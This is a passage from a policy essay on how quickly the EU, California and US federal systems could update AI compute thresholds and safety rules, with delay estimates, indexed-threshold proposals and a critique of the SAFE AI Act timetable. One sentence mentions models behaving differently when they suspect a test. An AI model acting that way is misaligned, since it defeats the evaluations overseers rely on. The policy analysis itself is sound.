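Some dangers require action before any of these procedures could finish. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. OSHA can already issue an emergency rule at once if workers face a grave danger, but it is supposed to replace the rule with a permanent one within six months. In 2021 a federal appeals court counted ten such rules in 50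 years. Opponents had challenged six in court, and only one of those six had survived. An emergency power can let an agency start quickly, but the agency still needs good evidence and a judge who will hear the case within days.

Congress can also shorten the ordinary procedure. GAO found that for 84 of 123 major rules issued without a published proposal, agencies cited a statute that allowed them to skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content or set too short a deadline. The agencies often invited comments afterwards but did not always answer them. This weaker consultation seems acceptable for a small change to a compute threshold, but it would be bad for a rule on who may train a frontier model at all.

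### One outdated threshold in three systems

Suppose better training methods have made a compute threshold ten times too high for the dangers it is meant to catch, and everyone agrees on this in 2027. How soon a lower threshold takes effect depends on the regulatory system.

In the EU, the Commission might need five months to consult experts and draft the change, a month for public comments, a month to adopt it and three months for possible objections, or ten months in all. In California, the department would put the change in its next annual report, which would be six months away on average. If legislators passed a bill that year, it would normally take effect the following January, a year after the report. That makes 18 months. (A two-thirds vote could bring the law into force as soon as the governor signed it.)

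A federal agency with power to change the number by rule would need 20 months on a fairly optimistic timetable: six months of drafting, two White House reviews of three months each, two months for comments, four months to answer them and a final wait of two months. That is less than half the average GAO found.

Training methods would keep improving during the delay. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *m* months it has fallen by a factor of *g*^(*m*/12):

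| System | Estimated delay | Further fall if *g* = 3 | Further fall if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | 10 months | 2.5-fold | 4.5-fold |
| California's yearly recommendation and a new law | 18 months | 5-fold | 15-fold |
| US agency rule | 20 months | 6-fold | 20-fold |

At the faster rate, by the time California and the federal agency had cut the threshold tenfold, it would have needed another cut of more than tenfold. The delays could be longer if somebody sued, an election intervened or the legislature didn't agree at the first attempt. An agency isn't clearly faster than a state legislature here. The European system is faster because the AI Act authorised the change in advance and lets it take effect unless legislators object.

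Legislators could remove most of the delay by writing a schedule into the statute instead of a single number. Tax brackets in the United States rise with inflation without a new vote each year. Similarly, a compute threshold could fall by a factor of three each year unless the regulator published reasons to stop it. Starting from 10^26 operations, it would reach about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If the true rate of improvement were sixfold a year, the right threshold by then would be 2.8 × 10^24, so the schedule would be four times too high, compared with 36 times for a fixed threshold. Developers could also see years ahead when the law would reach them. The law would still need a revenue or spending test to spare small companies.

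### From principles to detailed rules

A schedule works for a number that moves in a fairly predictable direction, but legislators can't use one to specify what a good safeguard against biological misuse will look like in 2029. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and four colleagues, proposes starting with broad duties for frontier developers, under close supervision by a regulator that is quickly building its own expertise. As the regulator learned which practices worked, it would replace some of the broad duties with specific rules, so the requirements would be flexible at first and more certain later.

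Different subjects would be ready for detailed rules at different times. Several laws already set precise deadlines for incident reports. Rules on protecting model files from theft could come next, because security engineers have decades of experience with access controls and locked-down computers. Methods for testing whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test are nowhere near ready. One sensible condition for writing a detailed rule would be that two competent evaluators can run the same test on the same model and get the same result. Under that condition, the duties that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised in OpenAI's blueprint would have to wait.

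Schuett and colleagues' plan is weakest in its first few years. A broad duty gives the regulator a lot of discretion just when it has the least experience, and developers know far more than the officials supervising them. The plan therefore depends heavily on the regulator getting money and staff early. If Congress passed the broad duties but left CAISI with $11 million a year, the principles might never turn into rules.

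The SAFE AI Act's timetable has the same problem. Most of its duties would begin 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would not start until December 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's biggest fault. Yet 18 months would also be a tight deadline for the regulator, which would have to hire evaluators, place them inside companies and write safety standards. The agencies GAO studied took an average of about two and a half years just to propose a rule.

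The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers almost from the start, before the regulator had published any standards for a safe model. A developer could therefore face an order as unpredictable as the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Congress could improve the timetable by starting with the duties that need no new science. Large developers already report incidents and publish safety frameworks under California's law, so they could do the same for the federal government within weeks. The regulator could issue temporary standards for containing dangerous tests after six months, take comments while they were in force, and use the remaining year to work on the release standards.
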